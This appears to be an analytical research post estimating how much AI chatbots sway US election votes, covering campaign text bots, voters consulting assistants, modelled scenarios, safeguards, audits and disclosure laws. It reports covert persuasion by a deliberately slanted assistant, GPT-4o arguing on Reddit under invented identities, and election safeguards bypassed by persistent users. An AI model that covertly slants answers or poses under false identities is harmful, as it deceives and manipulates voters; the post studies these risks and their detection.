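The best-documented case came before the midterms, in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes how the group Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The text introduced "a virtual assistant" and invited questions about the record of Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. By the group's own figures, it texted more than 1.1 million people and over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 percent. Taylor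 won easily, but her victory doesn't show whether the bot helped, because there was no comparison group of similar voters who got no texts.

Other figures from the industry are harder to interpret. Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. It also said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 100 texts. Both could be true if each person received several texts. At five texts each, the company would have contacted 500,000 people and talked with 4 to 6 percent of them. The company might also count people who reply "stop" as responding. Tadepalli cites a CBS News report that 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted responded to its chatbot.

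Most of these exchanges are probably shorter than the ones in experiments. Vector Political says 10 to 20 percent of the people who reply go on to exchange ten or more texts. If that was also true in Wisconsin, only 1,000 to 2,000 of the 1.1 million people contacted had a conversation of that length.

Low reply rates also make the effect hard to measure. Suppose Defend Our Courts had texted a random half of its 1.1 million voters, and the bot had raised turnout by 4 percentage points among those who replied. Turnout in the whole texted group would rise by less than 0.04 points, while chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.2 points between the two halves. A better test would wait until people reply, then randomly assign them to a bot that discusses the candidate or one that discusses something neutral. With 10,000 people, the margin of error would be about 2 points, small enough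 to detect a 4-point effect. Measuring vote choice would be harder because it would require a survey that many people would ignore.

### Voters who ask a chatbot

Many voters start political conversations with chatbots themselves, whereas a campaign has to interrupt people to get them talking to its bot. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them. That is roughly a fifth of adults, though the figure covers searches on any subject.

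Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week. The table shows the share of US conversations on Claude.ai in each category.

| Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% |

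These are shares of conversations, and the share of users is larger. If the average user had 20 conversations a week and nobody asked about elections twice, the 0.51 percent would come from about 10 percent of users, and the 0.01 percent from about 0.2 percent.

Political use rose sharply as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10 percent of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that get little attention.

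An earlier analysis, Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, found a similar pattern in Anthropic's public data from April and May 2026. Politics made up about 0.5 percent of US conversations. That is much lower than 5.75 percent, probably because it counts only conversations primarily about politics and public records. Only 3 percent of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The researchers compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations about politics by about 20 percent.

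More people may get voting advice than these categories suggest, because a voter can get a recommendation without asking for one directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles Democrat who photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to vote. Claude declined. She then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. Another Californian, Robert Siebelink, faced 61 candidates for governor. He asked Claude which ones matched his values and completed his ballot in under half an hour.

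These voters were looking for help, so even an unintentionally slanted answer could affect them. Yamil Velez, who led the covert persuasion experiment, told the New York Times that chatbots probably favor candidates who are more vocal in local news and on social media. David Rand warned that chatbots tend to mirror users' biases.

Some campaigns are adapting to chatbots by publishing more material in formats they handle well, such as bullet points. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that voters ask candidates about things ChatGPT has told them, and that campaigns pay for software that monitors its answers. A study covered by NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republicans' economic message than of the Democrats'. The researchers attributed such differences partly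 to how consistently a party presents its case across campaign material, official records and the news. A campaign may therefore be able to influence a chatbot's answers without help from the company that runs the chatbot.

### Three scenarios

The effect on an electorate is reach multiplied by the effect among the people reached and the share of that effect that lasts. Applying this formula to a Senate race with 3 million voters shows how differently a campaign's text bot, a slanted assistant and ordinary advertisements work. The inputs are assumptions, based on measured results where possible, and the effects are in percentage points of the vote.

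**A campaign's text bot.** In this scenario, a campaign texts every voter and 1 percent reply. Talking with the bot moves their vote by 4 points, slightly less than each Canadian chatbot did in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. The 4-point assumption is generous because most text conversations are short and the Canadian effect was larger than the American one. Short replies may also weaken the bot. In the contest with expert persuaders, an AI limited to human speed and length lost about 30 percent of its effect.

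**An assistant slanted by its owner.** This scenario assumes that a fifth of voters use the assistant. In one version, it slips arguments into conversations about other things. Covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of an open conversation in the eight-week field experiment, so the assumed effect is 0.4 points, averaged over all users. In the other version, the assistant slants its answers only when people ask about the race. A fifth of its users, or 4 percent of voters, are assumed to ask, and the answers move them by 4 points.

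**Ordinary advertisements.** The ads reach 60 percent of voters, but only half of them pay attention, so the effective reach is 30 percent. The effect is 1.2 points, the average for down-ballot advertisements in the 2020 survey experiments.

The UK conversations kept about 40 percent of their effect after a month, which means that it halved roughly every three weeks. If the other effects fade at the same rate:

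*share that lasts = 0.5^(weeks before the election ÷ 3)*

The last three columns show the change in vote share on election day, depending on when the persuasion ends.

| Scenario | Reach | Effect among those reached | Ends on the eve of the election | Three weeks before | Ten weeks before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text bot | 1% | 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Assistant, covert arguments | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
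| Assistant, slanted election answers | 4% | 4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| Advertisements | 30% | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.036 |

With three weeks to go, the text bot wins about 600 of the 3 million votes and the advertisements win 5,400. The advertising figure may be too high, because Kalla and Broockman's estimate that campaigns persuade 1 in 800 of the people they contact would give a change of 0.075 points, or 2,250 votes. The ten-week figures are probably too low, because persuasion tends to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In the contest with expert persuaders, 14 percent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, whereas halving every three weeks would have left almost nothing.

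A campaign that wants more votes from its text bot should work on getting replies before it looks for a more persuasive model. In the three-week case, making the bot twice as persuasive would win another 600 votes, while getting 20 percent of voters to reply would win another 11,400.

The covert assistant already has a large audience, so its effect is limited mainly by how little each user's opinion changes. If its hidden arguments worked as well as an open conversation, they would move the vote by 0.8 points. The fading of persuasion over time matters less here because the assistant can keep presenting arguments until election day. It also matters less for slanted election answers, since people ask most of their questions just before they vote.

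Advertisements have a small effect on each person but reach many people. Their reach can't grow much further, so timing matters most, and a campaign can buy more ads in the final week.

The results would look different in a race that few voters know much about. Suppose 4 percent of voters ask the assistant about two unfamiliar judges, and its slanted answer decides how a quarter of them vote. That would move the result by one percentage point, and the effect would have little time to fade before they voted. Nobody has measured how often people follow such advice, but Claude's users ask for it most often in these contests.

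The effects of opposing campaigns' text bots and advertisements would partly cancel out. A politically slanted assistant might have no equivalent on the other side, although its users could ask a different chatbot.

### Will the gap between experiments and elections close?

Three commentators argued in the autumn of 2026 that AI is less influential in the world than experiments suggest. Simon thinks being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention and shifting views they already hold. Linch, writing for Forethought, defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and capturing attention. By that standard, Linch places today's AI between the median person and the median professional, giving more weight to its limited visible impact than to its wins in experiments.

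Tadepalli goes further and finds no evidence of AI persuasion in real politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, yet they lost badly, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that effective AI persuasion would have helped Republicans beat their polls.

This is good evidence against a swing of several points, but it can't rule out the effects in the table, which are far too small to detect given a four-point polling error. AI-generated advertisements are static messages, so their failure is weak evidence about conversations. Some uses of AI may also still be unknown. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) points out that the Trump campaign's heavy use of digital advertising in 2016 became clear only afterwards, and suggests the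 same could happen with AI in 2026.

Tadepalli's other example is foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The operations failed to find an audience, so their results don't show whether their arguments would have persuaded people.

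Experiments could also understate what AI can do, because ethical researchers can't test everything an unscrupulous persuader would try. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o. In one, OpenAI paid people to rate its written arguments, which scored at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the other, researchers secretly let it argue on Reddit under invented identities, including a trauma counselor, and it changed minds at about the 98th percentile. The tests measured different things, so the gap doesn't show how much the lies helped.

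Others expect much greater influence. In *Import AI 462* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the results of the contest with expert persuaders "definitive". *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which AI influences a person, their allies and nearly everything they read at the same time. If that happened, the formula would underestimate the effect, because it treats each voter separately and leaves out what friends and colleagues say afterwards. No experiment has tested persuasion of that kind, and current campaign bots fall far short of it.

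The gap would most plausibly close through more people using familiar assistants. Simon's argument about attention applies to a campaign that has to interrupt Carol, the salon owner, while she is working, but not if she photographs her ballot and asks an assistant for help. If the assistant's owner wanted to influence her, it would already have her attention and probably some of her trust.

The other proposed routes look weaker so far. Better memory would mainly give the assistant more personal data, which added little in the UK experiments. Voice might help. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) quotes a Republican operative who expects AI agents to phone voters, but people would still have to answer and stay on the line.

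Training models to persuade has better evidence behind it. Hackenburg and Tappin, two of the researchers who led the UK experiments, expect training and instructions to be the main source of AI's persuasive power in the near future. Gains from training would matter most where reach is already high. In the three-week case, raising the text bot's effect from 4 points to 5 would gain the campaign only another 150 votes.

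### What companies can prevent

AI companies prohibit some of these uses. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that customers may not use Claude to run deceptive political campaigns or spread misleading information about voting. The company tested two models with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, and both responded appropriately at least 99.8 percent of the time. In simulated influence operations, where someone works toward a harmful goal over several messages, one model responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and the other 94 percent.

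Persistent users may get around such safeguards. Norden and Harris tested six popular AI models in *The Second AI Election* (2026) and found their election safeguards easy to bypass. Campaigns can also run open models on their own computers, where a provider can't monitor their use. The usage rules that protect voters from a company's customers don't stop the company from slanting its own assistant.

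Outside audits are a better defense against that. In the eight-week experiment, the covert assistant raised basic income in 11 percent of the conversations where the topic could plausibly come up. An auditor who asked the assistant 100 suitable questions would expect about 11 unprompted mentions and would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing none.

Less obvious slants would be harder to prove. The NOTUS example shows that one party can come across better because its message is more consistent, so an uneven answer doesn't prove that the company intended it. Anthropic tests whether its models treat opposing views with equal depth, and its two models scored 95 and 96 percent in April 2026. Outsiders can repeat the test because Anthropic has published it along with the data. A bigger problem is that an assistant could slant its answers only for certain users. Auditors with new accounts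 might never see those answers, so they would need accounts with realistic histories or conversations donated by real users.

Political pressure can push AI companies to correct a bias, or to favor whoever is in power. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicized its neutrality work while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". Audits by groups with different political views would make it easier to notice if a company's AI favored those in power.

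Public distrust also offers some protection. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that people will trust models less if the models become unreliable. Trust may fall over time, especially after a scandal, but users are unlikely to notice unreliability quickly on their own, since participants in the contest with expert persuaders were very poor at spotting false claims.

### Do the rules for advertising cover conversations?

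American law mostly deals with fake images and undisclosed AI. Deseret News (2026) reports that 29 states either ban political deepfakes or require campaigns to disclose them, but these laws don't affect how chatbots describe candidates. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking with a virtual assistant, according to NPR.

Such labels may do more in advertisements than in conversations. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that voters trusted videos less when they carried an AI disclaimer. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British chatbot experiment, an AI label made no difference, but revealing the chatbot's goal and instructions halved its effect. The Wisconsin bot already called itself a virtual assistant. Requiring it to also state who was paying for it and what it was meant to get the voter to do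 would probably protect people more.

The European Union's political advertising rules, in force since October 2025, come closer to this. According to The Decoder, advertisements must carry a label and disclose who paid, how much, and which election they concern. Advertisers need people's explicit, separate consent to target them using personal data, and may not use sensitive data such as political views or ethnicity for profiling.

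These rules would probably cover a party's text bot, or at least its opening message, because the party is sending it to win votes. It is less clear how they apply to replies that a model writes during the conversation. They are poorly suited to an ordinary assistant's answer to a voter's question, even if the assistant's owner has slanted it, since there may be no advertiser, payment or campaign to disclose. The EU's AI Act also requires labels on some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but a label would not reveal a slant.

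The targeting rules also restrict the use of personal data, which adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. A bot with no data about Carol can still ask what worries her. Consent rules are worth having for privacy, and could stop a campaign from storing her answer to target her later, but most of the conversation's effect would remain.

### Forecasts

If reply rates stay below 2 percent, text bots will very probably move the vote in any statewide race by less than 0.1 points through 2028. Even a permanent 5-point effect among people who reply would produce only a 0.1-point change across everyone texted at that rate. A randomized field experiment that found a larger change across everyone texted would overturn this forecast, as would independently confirmed reply rates above 10 percent. The same reasoning applies to AI phone calls if the reply rate is replaced by the share of people who answer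 and stay on the line.

If more voters ask AI assistants about their ballots, the first measurable effect on votes will probably appear in a judicial or local race or a ballot measure, because voters know little about these choices and are more willing to ask for a recommendation. An experiment that randomly varied the assistants' answers would test this. The forecast would be wrong if people usually ignored advice about unfamiliar candidates, or followed advice just as often when voting for president.

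If a major company deliberately slanted its assistant for several months before a national election, the effect on a well-known race would likely be less than half a point, because covert arguments are weak and most users never ask about the race. Outsiders would also probably detect a slant that applied to all users. A field experiment in which covert arguments moved votes by 2 or 3 points among users would overturn the estimate of the effect. Evidence that a company had kept a slant hidden through an entire campaign, perhaps by showing it only to selected users, would undermine the prediction about detection.

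Longer memory will probably add less than 1 point to the average effect of a political conversation on a 0 to 100 agreement scale, if assistants use it mainly to adapt their arguments. Personal data has added about half a point so far. This forecast is less certain than the one about text bots, because no experiment has tracked political persuasion over a long relationship with an assistant that remembers the user. The forecast would be wrong if memory added 3 points in a trial lasting six months or more.

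Laws that only require chatbots to disclose that they are AI will hardly change how persuasive they are, since most people already know they are talking to AI. Requiring campaign bots to disclose their sponsor and goal should reduce persuasion noticeably, though perhaps by less than the 50% found in Britain, where the notice also revealed that the bot had been told to hide its goal. A real campaign could test this by randomly varying the notice. If the plain AI label reduced persuasion as much as the fuller notice, the simpler rule would be enough.
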